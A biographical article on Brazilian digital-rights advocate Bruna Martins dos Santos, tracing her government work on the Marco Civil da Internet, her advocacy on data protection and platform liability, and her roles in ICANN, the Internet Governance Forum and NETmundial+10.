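# Bruna Martins dos Santos: from Brazilian digital-rights advocacy to WITNESS

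## Legal training and early work in the Brazilian government

Bruna Martins dos Santos, who often appears in conference programmes as Bruna Santos, is a Brazilian digital-rights advocate and a lawyer by training. She works for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and technology. Her staff page there lists her as "Policy and Advocacy Manager, Technology Threats and Opportunities". The Technology Threats and Opportunities team tries to reduce the harm that new technology does to human rights work.

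Bruna Martins dos Santos held four posts in Brazil's federal administration between 2009 and 2016, before she began lobbying governments. In those years Brazil drafted, debated and passed the Marco Civil da Internet, its 2014 law on internet rights and duties, also called the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet. Short biographies often credit her with a part in that law, but the extent of her role is harder to establish than they suggest.

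She received a law degree from the Centro Universitário de Brasília in 2013. The university and year come from ICANNWiki's *User:Bruna Martins dos Santos*, a user page she probably wrote herself. In 2014 she attended the Brazilian School of Internet Governance (EGI.br); that date also comes from ICANNWiki.

She then began a master's at the University of Brasília. The Internet Society's undated profile, *Bruna Santos*, describes her as "currently pursuing" the degree, with internet regulation as her subject. In *Bruna Santos*, a first-person note for a March 2017 meeting of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, she said she planned to study transparency in different models of governing the domain name system. WITNESS lists only her law degree, so there is no good evidence that she finished the master's.

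### The first two ministries

Her entry in ICANNWiki, a reference site about ICANN and the people involved with it, gives the fullest account of her government years. The dates of all four posts come from that entry, and she probably supplied them.

Her first post was at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, from 2009 to 2011. She followed multilateral negotiations on internet governance and bilateral agreements on information technology. She also helped with the Brazilian delegation's preparatory meetings before sessions of ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum that discusses internet policy but makes no binding decisions.

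From 2011 to 2013 she worked at the Ministry of Justice, where she supported the "draft analysis" of the Marco Civil and other internet bills, and supported and advised on the government's online public consultations. ICANNWiki gives no job title for either post. The first title it lists is from 2013, the year she received her degree, which suggests that she did the earlier work as a student.

### How Brazil wrote the Marco Civil

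The Marco Civil grew out of anger at Bill 84/1999, which critics called the "AI-5 Digital" after the 1968 decree with which Brazil's military dictatorship suspended civil liberties. The bill was one of 26 proposals for regulating the internet before Congress at the end of 2009 (Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás, 2015, *Inovadora e democrática. Mas e daí?*). The critics' protest led the Ministry of Justice to ask the public what a law on internet rights should contain.

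Barros (2016), in *Os desafios das consultas públicas online*, reconstructed how the consultation worked. The first round ran from 29 October to 17 December 2009. The ministry, working with a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, posted a discussion text on a government blogging platform and let anyone who registered comment on it. The text covered individual and collective rights, the responsibilities of companies and others online, and guidelines for government. The organisers reported more than 800 contributions. Bragatto and her co-authors, who excluded stray links and comments sent by letter or e-mail, counted 686 comments from 130 participants, two of whom sent 254 between them. Although anyone could take part, a small and rather expert group wrote much of the commentary. The drafting team printed the comments and spent two days reading and discussing them.

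The team then wrote a bill of 34 articles and put it online in April and May 2010. This time people could comment on each article, paragraph or item, and they left 1,168 comments. Companies and associations could send letters, which the ministry published with a comment box underneath. When the phone company Claro wrote that the bill should not guarantee net neutrality (the equal treatment of all internet traffic) without further study, people posted nine replies the same day.

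Five of the 34 articles changed or disappeared while the round was still open. Article 20 was the most contested. Its first version let a provider take down content at the request of a person offended by it. Commenters objected that this would endanger free expression, and the drafters rewrote the article to require a court order. The article drew 159 comments, 92 on the first version and 67 on the second.

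In April 2012, once the bill was in Congress, the Chamber of Deputies ran a third round on its own e-Democracia site, where users left 104 comments on the bill's articles and 52 proposals for new wording. Alessandro Molon, the deputy in charge of the bill, published a table showing the original text beside each change, with the name of whoever had suggested it. Barros considers this one of the better features of the process, since the ministry had never told contributors what became of their comments. He is more critical of how hard the debate was to follow for newcomers to the subject.

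The final law kept the court-order requirement as Article 19 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 12.965, de 23 de abril de 2014*, 2014). Under the original rule, a platform owed damages for what its users posted only if a court had specifically ordered it to remove the material and it had failed to do so in time, within the technical limits of its service. An order was void unless it identified the material precisely enough for the platform to find it. Lawyers use the term intermediary liability for rules on when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post.

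If someone posts a false accusation against a shopkeeper and the platform does nothing when the shopkeeper complains, the platform owes no damages under Article 19. The shopkeeper has to go to a judge, and the platform becomes liable only if it ignores the judge's order. Congress stated in the article that its purpose was to protect free expression and prevent censorship. A platform that risks damages after every complaint has a strong incentive to delete whatever anyone complains about.

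The burden falls on people with valid complaints, who must sue and wait while the post stays up. Congress eased this by allowing claims about honour, reputation and personality rights in the small claims courts, and by letting judges order early removal where the evidence was clear and the harm hard to repair. Under Article 21, a notice from the victim was enough to oblige a platform to act on nudity or private sexual acts published without the consent of the people shown. Congress left copyright for a separate law. According to Registro.br, the Brazilian domain registry, the central debate when Article 19 later reached the Supreme Court was whether platforms should have to answer for posts before any court order.

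### NETmundial and the Arena

In 2013 she moved to the General Secretariat of the Presidency, the office that handled the president's relations with civil society. As a legal assistant in its Department of Institutional Affairs, she assessed whether bills were constitutional, well drafted and relevant to the Secretariat's work. She also supported online consultations. The post put her close to NETmundial, a meeting on the future of internet governance that Brazil hosted in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014.

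NETmundial is a good example of what people in this field call multistakeholder governance. In ordinary multilateral diplomacy, governments negotiate and decide, whereas the multistakeholder model also includes companies, technical experts and civil society in making the rules. Marília Maciel of the Fundação Getulio Vargas told ComCiência, a Brazilian science magazine, that multilateralism alone was not enough to make internet policy. Article 24 of the Marco Civil likewise directs public authorities to set up governance with the participation of government, business, civil society and academia.

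The idea for the meeting came from talks between President Dilma Rousseff and ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, in October 2013, according to RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes With Multistakeholder Statement*. People from 46 countries sent in 188 contributions, and the public then made 1,370 comments, according to NETmundial (2014). About 1,480 people from 97 countries took part, some remotely. Of these participants, 23% came from civil society, 20% from the private sector, 19% from government, and 10% each from the technical community and academia. The rest had other backgrounds.

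The participants adopted a statement of principles and a roadmap, both non-binding, by a strained consensus. APC, an international network of civil society groups, recorded objections to both content and process from Russia, India and Cuba, and from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which spoke for part of civil society. Some participants felt that, because drafting decisions were improvised, a few people influenced the text more than the public comments did. Many governments complained that they had no proper chance to review and approve the result.

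ICANNWiki lists Martins dos Santos as curator of a parallel event, the Arena NETmundial, which ran from 22 to 24 April. According to Serpro's *ArenaNETmundial discute os rumos da internet*, her employer, the General Secretariat, organised it with the city of São Paulo and CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers the Brazilian internet. Serpro, the federal data-processing company, was a sponsor. The Internet Society nonetheless calls the event a civil society unconference, meaning a conference whose participants set the agenda, and civil society did fill much of the programme. Admission was free, and there were concerts and free-software workshops as well as debates on surveillance, copyright and human rights online.

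In the Internet Governance Forum's *Crowdsourced Ideas For IG* (2014), the transcript of a September workshop in Istanbul, Ricardo Poppi, an official at the General Secretariat, explained how they put it together. From February, his team held open meetings in São Paulo every week or two. They presented the latest plan, took suggestions and came back with a new version. Anyone could propose speakers and themes in an online spreadsheet. When people at the meetings asked for room to run their own sessions, the team opened a call for activities, and the Web We Want campaign funded grants.

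The Arena also had an online consultation, built to reach people who would never comment on a diplomatic draft. It asked what kind of internet they wanted, what its future should be and how governance should work. Visitors saw two randomly chosen proposals at a time and picked one or wrote their own. They cast almost 280,000 votes on about 300 proposals. One visitor could vote many times, so the total doesn't show how many people took part.

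Given how the programme was assembled, "curator" can hardly mean that she chose it alone. The title fits her employer and her other duties, and the Internet Society also describes her as working on the Arena, but both profiles probably rely on information she provided. According to ICANNWiki, she also attended NETmundial itself in the government delegation. Her absence from the government names on the list that NETmundial (2014) published beforehand proves little, because the list includes only people who agreed to appear on it.

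The two strands of her work came together on the Arena's first day. The audience at the opening debate, on the Marco Civil, watched live as the Senate passed the bill unanimously. Rousseff signed it the next day at NETmundial. Serpro's *ArenaNETmundial comemora aprovação do Marco Civil* reports that the justice minister, José Eduardo Cardozo, told the Arena that the public had made two thousand contributions and that the government had accepted a good part of them. Two thousand is about right for the ministry's two rounds combined. "A good part" is generous, since Barros counted five changed articles, though one was the liability rule.

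### Her part in the Marco Civil

In her last government post, from 2014 to 2016, she was a legal adviser in the Executive Office of the President. She reviewed bills on social matters awaiting the president's approval or veto, drafted regulations and wrote opinions on the legal merit of laws and decrees. She also advised on Brazil's Access to Information Law, under which citizens can request government records. In her 2017 note for ICANN, she described this period as three years of human rights work at the Presidency and wrote that she had joined "the regulatory discussions" on the Marco Civil and on data protection bills.

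Other people describe her role in stronger terms. The Internet Governance Forum's *Martins dos Santos, Bruna* says she "actively contributed to the construction" of the Marco Civil and of the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018. Open Government Partnership's *Bruna Martins dos Santos* calls her a "proactive contributor" to shaping both laws.

Both of the ministry's consultation rounds on the Marco Civil were over by the end of May 2010, when by her own record Martins dos Santos was at the Foreign Ministry. The drafters had therefore replaced takedown on request with a court order before she arrived at the Ministry of Justice. In 2010 Brazilian embassies sent the drafting team 35 reports on how other countries handled liability, user records and anonymity, but nothing connects her with them. The 2012 round took place while she was at the Ministry of Justice, but the Chamber ran it.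 Her profile lists support for government consultations on the Marco Civil, and it is hard to tell which ones it means. She may have helped the ministry follow the Chamber's round, or the dates in the profile may be imprecise.

She did not lead the work either. Serpro names Paulo Rená as the manager of the collaborative drafting project, and Molon steered the text through the Chamber. According to her career record, she assisted with legal analysis of the bill while it was before Congress, which does not make her an author of the law. None of these profiles ties her to a particular provision. Her role also does not show what she thought of Article 19 at the time, since a junior official who analyses a bill for a ministry is not arguing for it in her own name.

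The half of the claim about her later work at the Presidency may be better founded. A law like the Marco Civil needs a decree to fill in the details, and Brazil held a separate consultation on that decree. *A primeira fase da consulta pública da regulamentação do Marco Civil* (Nicolás, Sampaio and colleagues, 2017) reports around 1,200 comments in the first phase. The government issued the decree on 11 May 2016, while she was at the Executive Office, and amended it a decade later through *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026). Her phrase "regulatory discussions" fits this stage well, although she did not specify which discussions she meant.

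### Research at LAPIN

After government she turned to research and consulting. By March 2017 ICANN listed her under the University of Brasília, where she worked at LAPIN, a research group on private law and the internet. The Internet Society describes her as the group's coordinator. The ICANNWiki entry, which is more specific and probably more accurate, describes her as one of the coordinators of the group's internet governance track. The entry also lists her paper on models of participation in internet governance and what Brazil's model contributes to them. Neither profile gives the date she joined the group.

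LAPIN soon had a chance to argue about the Marco Civil before the Supreme Court, which held a public hearing on two cases on 2 and 5 June 2017. InternetLab's *Public hearing on encryption and WhatsApp blockages* describes both cases. ADPF 403 concerned whether judges who ordered the blocking of WhatsApp had violated the freedom of communication. ADI 5527 challenged two penalties in Article 12 of the Marco Civil, which allow a provider's activities to be temporarily suspended or prohibited outright if it breaks the law's rules on data and communications.

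According to ICANNWiki, LAPIN acted as *amicus curiae*, a third party that a court admits to a case to offer arguments. But when the court called the hearing, in Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Argüição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403*, it named three such parties, and LAPIN was not one of them. A later order, Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 403 / SE* (2017), lists the University of Brasília lab among the hearing's participants. Taking part in a public hearing does not by itself make a group an amicus, though the court may have admitted LAPIN as one later. The lab's listed speaker was Marcelo Amarante Ferreira Gomes. Martins dos Santos may have helped to prepare what he said, but neither the court order nor her profiles mention this.

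## Data protection and platform regulation in Brazilian civil society

### Coding Rights and the data protection authority

Martins dos Santos was still a researcher at LAPIN in October 2017, according to *Candidate SOI* (2017), her statement for an election among ICANN's non-commercial users. By September 2018 she had moved to Coding Rights, a women's organisation that promotes human rights in the digital world. In another election statement, *Nomination of Bruna Martins dos Santos*, she gave her title as advocacy strategist and wrote that the job involved legislative debates in Brazil and some international discussions on privacy, gender and free expression. In 2019 she was a policy and advocacy analyst there. Having reviewed bills for the Presidency for years, she now followed them for Radar Legislativo, a site that tracks legislation.

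The most pressing of them concerned the LGPD, which Congress had passed unanimously in 2018 to limit what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. President Michel Temer signed it but vetoed the creation of the ANPD, the authority meant to enforce it. At the very end of his term, he created the authority through Provisional Measure 869. Provisional measures have the force of law once issued, but lapse unless Congress approves them.

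Companies used the second round in Congress to push for changes to the law itself. In *LGPD e a estrutura de fiscalização brasileira*, a workshop proposal for the 2019 Brazilian internet forum, Barbosa and Doneda (2019) complained that business pressure had substantially changed the original text. They pointed to the rules on health data, the right to have a person review an automated decision, and special treatment for small firms and start-ups. The final text also kept the ANPD dependent on the Presidency for two years. Martins dos Santos was a listed speaker at the workshop, alongside a government official and the head of Brasscom, a technology industry association.

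President Jair Bolsonaro signed the result, Law 13.853, in July 2019. In an interview with Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, Martins dos Santos welcomed it, saying a limited authority was better than none. People could now take a complaint to the ANPD if the organisation holding their data had failed to resolve it, and the authority could demand information from public bodies. But she objected to the authority's place inside the Presidency. She said such an authority needs financial, functional and decision-making autonomy, and that Bolsonaro had granted only the last, which left it "capenga" (lame or hobbled).

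Decisional autonomy means that nobody can tell the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, how to rule. That autonomy is much weaker if an office the ANPD is investigating controls its staff and budget. The government had a practical argument for the arrangement, since the law created the ANPD without new spending and described its structure as temporary. But the executive was left free to decide, after two years, whether to turn the ANPD into an autarquia, a public body with its own legal personality and budget.

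The change came in 2022 through Provisional Measure 1.124, which Congress converted into law that October. Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestacao de Contas Mandato 2021 2023* (2023) describes how deputies and senators again tried to attach amendments to the LGPD, and how the organisation coordinated its response with other digital-rights groups. In September 2025 the government issued a further measure to make the ANPD a full regulatory agency with functional and financial autonomy. The legal defect she identified in 2019 has therefore largely gone, but no statute settles whether the agency will get enough money and staff to take on a ministry.

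### Data Privacy Brasil, the fellowship and the Coalizão

By 2021 she was working for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation. Its *Reporte Anual* (2022) lists her and Vinícius Silva under "Advocacy" among the people in the association that year. Her profiles don't include the date she left Coding Rights.

They are also vague about her time in Germany, where she held the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's German Chancellor Fellowship and was a visiting researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The fellowship brings graduates with some leadership experience from Brazil, China, India, Russia, South Africa and the United States to Germany for a year, according to HI ERN's *German Chancellor Fellowship for Marinna Pivatto*.

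The profiles that mention the fellowship don't give its dates or the title of her project. In an ICANN declaration of interests, Martins dos Santos listed her research fields as platform governance, internet governance, the multistakeholder model, and gender and access. She also listed the foundation and the WZB as her current employers and included a post she held at ICANN for the 2021 term, so she was probably in Berlin in 2021 or later. Open Government Partnership adds that she worked with Data Privacy Brasil during the fellowship, which is consistent with that timing. Journalists still described her as a WZB researcher in the spring of 2023. Most likely, the fellowship began in 2021 or 2022 and she kept the guest position after it ended. According to her Internet Governance Forum profile from the Berlin period, she also worked as an independent consultant on subjects including intermediary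 liability.

It also describes her as a member of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the coalition through which much of Brazilian civil society lobbies on digital rights. The Coalizão had 30 member organisations in 2019, when Congress was debating the ANPD, and more than 50 by 2024. In *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, her slides for the 2019 debate, Barbosa listed its methods as monitoring Congress, publishing research, contributing to public policy, going to court and running campaigns. The coalition has working groups on particular subjects, and the one on platform regulation produced its main study of that field.

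Martins dos Santos spoke for the Coalizão in the press and helped edit that study, but no profile lists a formal office for her in the coalition. This matters because her statements on platform regulation are close to the coalition's positions but not identical to them.

### Duty of care and the Marco Civil

Bill 2630, known as the "Fake News Bill", passed the Senate in 2020 and then spent years in the Chamber of Deputies. It gained urgency after 8 January 2023, when supporters of Bolsonaro stormed the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Court and the Presidency, having organised and broadcast much of the attack online. In late March the new government sent its own proposal, centred on a duty of care, to Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the bill.

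The idea comes from ordinary civil law. People and companies must take reasonable measures to prevent their activities from harming others, which is why a shop that leaves a wet floor unmarked may have to compensate a customer who slips. Applied to platforms, the government's text required them to act diligently and in good time to prevent or reduce illegal practices on their services. It named seven areas:

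- crimes against the democratic state
- terrorism
- crimes against children and adolescents
- racist crimes
- crimes against public health
- encouragement of suicide or self-harm
- gender violence

The obvious difficulty was the court-order rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil. That same week, the Supreme Court held a public hearing on whether the rule was constitutional. The journalist Liz Nóbrega asked Martins dos Santos and Ricardo Campos about this for an explainer by desinformante, a Brazilian outlet that covers disinformation. Campos directs the Legal Grounds for Privacy Design institute and teaches at Goethe University in Frankfurt.

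Martins dos Santos and Campos both criticised Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which since 1996 has shielded online services from liability for what users post, but they disagreed about Brazil's law, the Marco Civil. Martins dos Santos said a duty of care did not necessarily contradict the Marco Civil, because it had never granted absolute immunity. Campos wanted Article 19 of the law updated. He thought platforms arrange other people's content according to their own preferences and should therefore take on extra duties.

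Her premise is correct, since the law already made platforms liable in some cases. Whether her conclusion holds depends on how the state enforces the new duty. If a regulator fines a platform for an inadequate complaints system, Article 19 is unaffected, and a shopkeeper defamed in a post still needs a court order before the platform owes damages. But if the platform owes the shopkeeper damages simply because it was careless about the post, the court-order rule becomes much weaker.

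In *Referências internacionais em regulação de plataformas digitais*, the comparative study that Martins dos Santos co-edited, Riva likened the version of Bill 2630 that Silva published on 27 April 2023 to Britain's Online Safety Act. She read the British act as imposing a general duty without liability for individual posts. But she also noted that Silva's text made platforms jointly liable for damage from users' content on the subjects covered by a special protocol while that protocol was in force. Martins dos Santos's argument works for the general duty but is much harder to sustain for the protocol.

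Joan Barata, a lawyer who specialises in free expression, was more critical of the bill and argued that it threatened the protections in the Marco Civil. Article 19 was meant to remove platforms' incentive to delete content. On this view, the bill could restore that incentive and leave platforms making decisions that belong to judges.

Martins dos Santos also took this risk seriously. She told desinformante that platforms might respond to the new obligations with filters and moderation rules that removed posts of borderline legality, and that only testing the law in practice would show whether they did. Campos was not worried. He said platforms already moderate without any transparency, so legal criteria would shed light on "a black box".

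That is a good argument for disclosure, though it doesn't quite answer hers. Publishing the rules lets outsiders see how a platform treats doubtful posts, but the platform still has the same financial reason to remove them. A right to be told about a removal and to appeal it would do more, and Bill 2630 included due-process rules of that kind.

The Coalizão criticized the duty of care more strongly than she did. It warned that a duty to remove a wide range of content would give companies a quasi-judicial power, endanger free expression and privacy, and discourage encryption. It acknowledged that Silva's last text had narrowed that power, but still preferred the approach of the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Under that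 approach, the regulator examines how the service works, and the company has less reason to police each post.

Despite these objections, the coalition wanted Congress to correct the bill and pass it. It supported the transparency rules and wanted an independent regulator with civil society participation. Silva had dropped the planned supervisory body from the text under political pressure. The coalition opposed giving the job to Anatel, the telecommunications agency, which it thought lacked the expertise.

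### Disinformation and criminal law

Article 50 of the bill would also have criminalized the mass dissemination of messages containing facts the sender knew to be false. On 23 April 2024 the Coalizão launched Riva's study in the Chamber of Deputies, partly to argue against such provisions. Martins dos Santos, who by then worked for the campaign group Digital Action, spoke for the coalition.

In remarks carried by O Mundo Diplomático, she said that criminal law should be the last resort against disinformation. She wanted Congress first to require transparency, including about advertising, and specific policies on hate speech and political and gender violence. Platforms would also have to follow due process when they acted against users. She added that richer countries had regulated platforms more successfully, while in the Global South the companies had been applying their own rules.

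In its formal position, the Coalizão went a little further, arguing that criminal law did not belong in Bill 2630 because Brazil's criminal and electoral laws already covered the most serious conduct. A 2021 law, for example, sets a prison term of 4 to 12 years for attempting to depose a legitimately elected government.

Maria Paula Russo Riva researched and wrote the study that provided the evidence for this position. Martins dos Santos reviewed and edited it with Jonas Valente and Paulo Rená Santarém, who had managed the drafting of the Marco Civil. Riva collected her material between October and mid-November 2023 and compared it with Silva's April text on seven subjects, from the law's principles to platforms' legal representation in Brazil. She read the laws themselves where she could find them, using translation tools when necessary, and otherwise relied on articles about them. She counted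 104 laws in 71 countries or regional blocs and did not claim that the study was exhaustive.

Other parts of the study contradict the finding reported in the press that only three of these jurisdictions (Pakistan, France and the European Union) did not criminalise the spread of disinformation. The summary of findings says "only three", but the executive summary gives the same three as examples, and the chapter on liability adds a fourth, Germany, whose NetzDG covers how social networks handle complaints. The list of laws also includes an Austrian act on complaint handling and a Californian one on disclosure of moderation practices, and Riva describes neither as making the spread of disinformation a crime.

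Treating the three as countries is also a problem because Riva was classifying particular laws. The EU's Digital Services Act creates no disinformation offence, but the press report named Greece and Romania as EU members that criminalise disinformation. France has both a 2018 law on election disinformation and an 1881 press law, also on Riva's list, which makes it an offence to publish false news in bad faith where this disturbs the public peace. Pakistan passed an amendment in January 2025 that made spreading false information punishable by prison.

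The total of 104 includes bills that had not passed, such as an Argentine proposal and a Taiwanese draft that its sponsors had withdrawn. One of Riva's main starting points was a map of disinformation laws by the fact-checking agency Lupa. A search that starts there will turn up many criminal statutes, so the study can't show how common they are among platform laws in general. The press report's other number, 57 laws in 44 countries since 2016, is UNESCO's count.

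The study does document well how such laws go wrong. Many define false information so loosely that governments can use them against opponents and journalists, and Riva cites warnings about this from United Nations, European and Latin American bodies. This supports Martins dos Santos's caution, but it bears less directly on Article 50, which required both knowledge of the falsehood and mass distribution. A supporter of the offence could argue that those conditions were there to avoid the vagueness she feared, and that paid disinformation campaigns are the kind of case where a last resort might be needed.

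### The end of Bill 2630 and the ruling on Article 19

By the time of the launch, the bill had effectively been abandoned. Silva's text had reached the floor of the Chamber in the first half of 2023 but never came to a vote. The Coalizão blamed lobbying by the platforms and a disinformation campaign by the far right; Google had linked from its search page to its own criticism of the bill. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, discarded the text as "contaminated" by ideological debate and announced a working group to write another. Congress had still not passed a replacement when the Supreme Court decided the matter itself.

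On 26 June 2025 the court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court set rules that apply until Congress legislates. For most illegal content, a platform that receives a notice and fails to act can now be liable without a court order. Defamation claims, the main exception, still require a court order, as do claims over content in e-mail and private messaging. For paid advertisements, boosted posts and bot networks, the court presumes the platform liable unless it shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

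The court also adopted a duty of care covering the mass circulation of especially serious content, including attacks on democracy, terrorism, incitement to suicide, racism, violence against women and sexual crimes against children. A platform breaches this duty if it systemically fails to prevent or remove such material, and a single illegal post is not enough to prove such a failure. This is close to the structural approach the Coalizão had preferred, although the list of subjects resembles the government's 2023 proposal.

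Campos therefore got his update to Article 19, but from judges rather than legislators. The ruling complicates Martins dos Santos's view that the duty and the Marco Civil could coexist, because the court set aside part of Article 19 to accommodate the duty. But she had been discussing a bill, and Congress can amend its own law without finding it unconstitutional. Her narrower point, that Brazilian platforms never had absolute immunity, still holds.

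Congress did pass a law on children's rights on digital platforms. Data Privacy Brasil reported that the Senate approved Bill 2628/2022 on 27 August 2025. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it in September as Law 15.211, and it took effect in March 2026. It requires age checks and parental controls, and obliges platforms to remove content that violates children's rights once notified. The ANPD, which Martins dos Santos once called hobbled, enforces the law and so has a large part in platform regulation.

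Neither the ruling nor the children's law created a general crime of spreading disinformation. The court instead told platforms to set up complaint channels, give users due process and publish annual transparency reports. Martins dos Santos had wanted Brazil to try much the same tools first, though she had asked for Congress to pass them into law.

Her worry about over-removal can now be tested in practice, as she said it needed to be. Before the ruling, Meta, at least, was loosening its moderation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rights in Network Coalition’s Declaration Against the Regression in Meta’s Content Moderation* opposed that change. The new liability pushes platforms toward stricter moderation. The transparency reports may show whether platforms delete more than they did before June 2025, but a higher total could just as well mean they are finally removing illegal posts. To tell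 the difference, researchers would need to see a sample of the deleted posts and judge how many were lawful.

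## Roles in ICANN, the Internet Governance Forum and NETmundial+10

Alongside her jobs in Brazil and Germany, Martins dos Santos was active in international internet governance bodies for about ten years. ICANN makes policy for domain names, and the companies that run and sell the names are bound by contract to follow it. The IGF cannot make binding policy, and neither could NETmundial+10, the 2024 follow-up to a 2014 meeting in São Paulo.

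She entered ICANN and the IGF through programmes for newcomers. ICANNWiki lists a fellowship at the 2016 IGF for Latin America and the Caribbean, then three ICANN meetings in 2017. She was an ICANN fellow at ICANN58 in Copenhagen. At ICANN59 in Johannesburg she had a fellowship from the Non-Commercial Users Constituency (NCUC), which represents civil society users of domain names. At ICANN60 in Abu Dhabi she coached fellows. In December 2017 she went to the IGF in Geneva as an ambassador for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

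### Non-commercial users at ICANN

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) is the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic domain endings such as .com and .org. It does not make policy for country endings such as .br. Its Council starts a policy process, approves the working group's charter and timetable, and sends the recommendations to ICANN's board, which can adopt or reject them.

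ICANN's *Encontro conjunto* (2026), the Portuguese transcript of a March meeting between the Council and governments, records the Council's liaison to the governments announcing that Martins dos Santos would join remotely to speak about human rights. The Council had just started work on "associated domain checks", in which a registrar that finds one abusive domain looks for others linked to it. Jennifer Chung, a vice-chair, said the work would include checks on human rights and data protection.

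The Council has 21 members and votes in two houses, according to ICANN's *GNSO Council*. One house is for companies with ICANN contracts, which are the registries that run domain endings and the registrars that sell names to the public. The other has six commercial and six non-commercial members. A nominating committee appoints one voting member to each house and a non-voting adviser to the Council. The non-commercial members therefore hold six of the 13 votes in their house, one short of a majority, and need the support of a commercial member or the committee's appointee to win a vote even there.

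The six seats belong to the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which is made up of the NCUC and a constituency for not-for-profit organisations. Martins dos Santos rose through both the NCUC and the wider group. She held the Latin America and Caribbean seat on the NCUC executive committee, which ICANNWiki lists without dates. In June 2019 she stood unopposed for a one-year term as NCUC chair and received 252 weighted votes, with 36 abstentions (Bakoshi, 2019, *Results of 2019 NCUC Executive Committee Elections*).

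She next chaired the whole stakeholder group. ICANN's *Elections 2022* (2022) records that she had completed two terms and could not stand again. The terms lasted a year and began at ICANN's annual meeting, so she probably held the post from late 2020 to late 2022. She moved straight to the Council, in an election with three candidates for three seats. ICANN's *Elections 2024* (2024) lists five candidates for three seats in the election that returned her to the Council.

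She served four years on the Council, with her second term ending at the 2026 annual meeting. The November 2026 version of ICANN's *GNSO Council* lists Juan Manuel Rojas as the member from Latin America and the Caribbean. He had held a seat before her and nominated her in both elections.

She spoke on domain policy before she held the senior posts. At an NCUC session summarised in *GNSO*, from the digital-policy site Digital Watch, she reviewed the rules on geographic top-level names, which are domain endings that are also place names. She distinguished these from two-letter country codes, went through the restrictions in ICANN's applicant guidebook, and pointed to concerns among ICANN's governmental advisers. The best-known dispute of this kind was over .amazon, which the retailer wanted and Brazil and Peru opposed.

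### A vote on ICANN's accountability

One of her last votes concerned ICANN's accountability. The bylaws require regular reviews, but in 2025 the board postponed the next accountability review, and a "review of reviews" began instead. On 3 May 2026 the board approved a temporary article to bring the bylaws into line with these changes. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for individual internet users, petitioned to reject the article, warning that nothing guaranteed the new review would lead to agreed recommendations, or that ICANN would carry them out in time to protect its accountability.

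The Council met on 7 June to decide whether to support the petition. Supporting it required a simple majority in each house, according to ICANN's *Minutes of the Extraordinary GNSO Council Meeting 7 June 2026* (2026). Martins dos Santos said her group agreed with some of the petition's points but had not had enough time and did not support it, according to the transcript, ICANN's *GNSO Extraordinary Council Meeting* (2026). She asked the committee to file earlier next time.

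Susan Payne, the Council's chair, blamed the deadlines, calling the timings "nuts". The committee had taken all 21 days it was allowed to file, which left the Council seven. Nobody voted for the petition. The internet service providers gave a fuller reason for opposing it, arguing that rejection would leave the bylaws at odds with a half-finished review.

Martins dos Santos was giving her group's position, so the vote is weak evidence of her own view of the amendment. The episode is better evidence of how ICANN's procedures work in practice. The community can formally veto a change to the bylaws, but the registrars could not arrange a meeting to discuss this one before they had to vote.

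### The Internet Governance Forum

She influenced the agenda at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). From May 2017 to May 2019 she co-coordinated the Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society network that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, the United Nations summit of 2003 and 2005 that led to the IGF. According to her IGF profile, she also co-organised the best practice forum on gender and was a long-time volunteer there. Best practice forums are working groups that collect experience on a subject between the annual meetings.

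The same profile mentions her part in "roundtable 3A/B", a discussion of human rights in the digital era that fed into the UN Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation. The profile does not record what she argued there, so there is little basis for crediting her with any particular passage of the roadmap.

Her most senior post was on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which the UN Secretary-General appoints to advise on the programme of the Internet Governance Forum's annual meeting. The forum's *IGF MAG Renewal 2022 General guidance* allots up to 40% of the seats to governments and divides the rest equally among civil society, business and the technical community. Members serve one-year terms, with a limit of three in a row.

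Martins dos Santos served on the Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) from 2022 to 2024. The Forum's *MAG 2022 Members* lists 2022 as her first term, and its *MAG 2024 Members* lists 2024 as her third. Both describe her as an advocacy consultant and a member of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, although by April 2024 she was working for Digital Action. She is not on the 2025 list, for which the Forum recruited from former members under a special procedure, or on its list for 2026, *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*.

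MAG members help decide which sessions take place by scoring workshop proposals from around the world. They then meet in groups by theme to rank the proposals and make recommendations, according to the July 2022 agenda in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Second Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2022). This gives members power over who gets a platform, but not over what governments or companies do afterwards.

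### NETmundial+10 and the Global Digital Compact

NETmundial+10 took place in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024. Martins dos Santos sat on its High-Level Executive Committee, which invited speakers, and co-moderated a session on the main challenges of digital governance. NETmundial+10 (2024) describes the resulting declaration as the non-binding product of an open, bottom-up process. The declaration's São Paulo guidelines set out principles and practical steps for involving different groups in internet policy.

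In her opening remarks, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Global challenges for the governance of the digital world* (2024), she said it was time to reinforce important principles, update the debate and keep putting the multistakeholder approach into practice. She was partly presenting a definition the organisers had written, so they are less personal than her remarks later that year.

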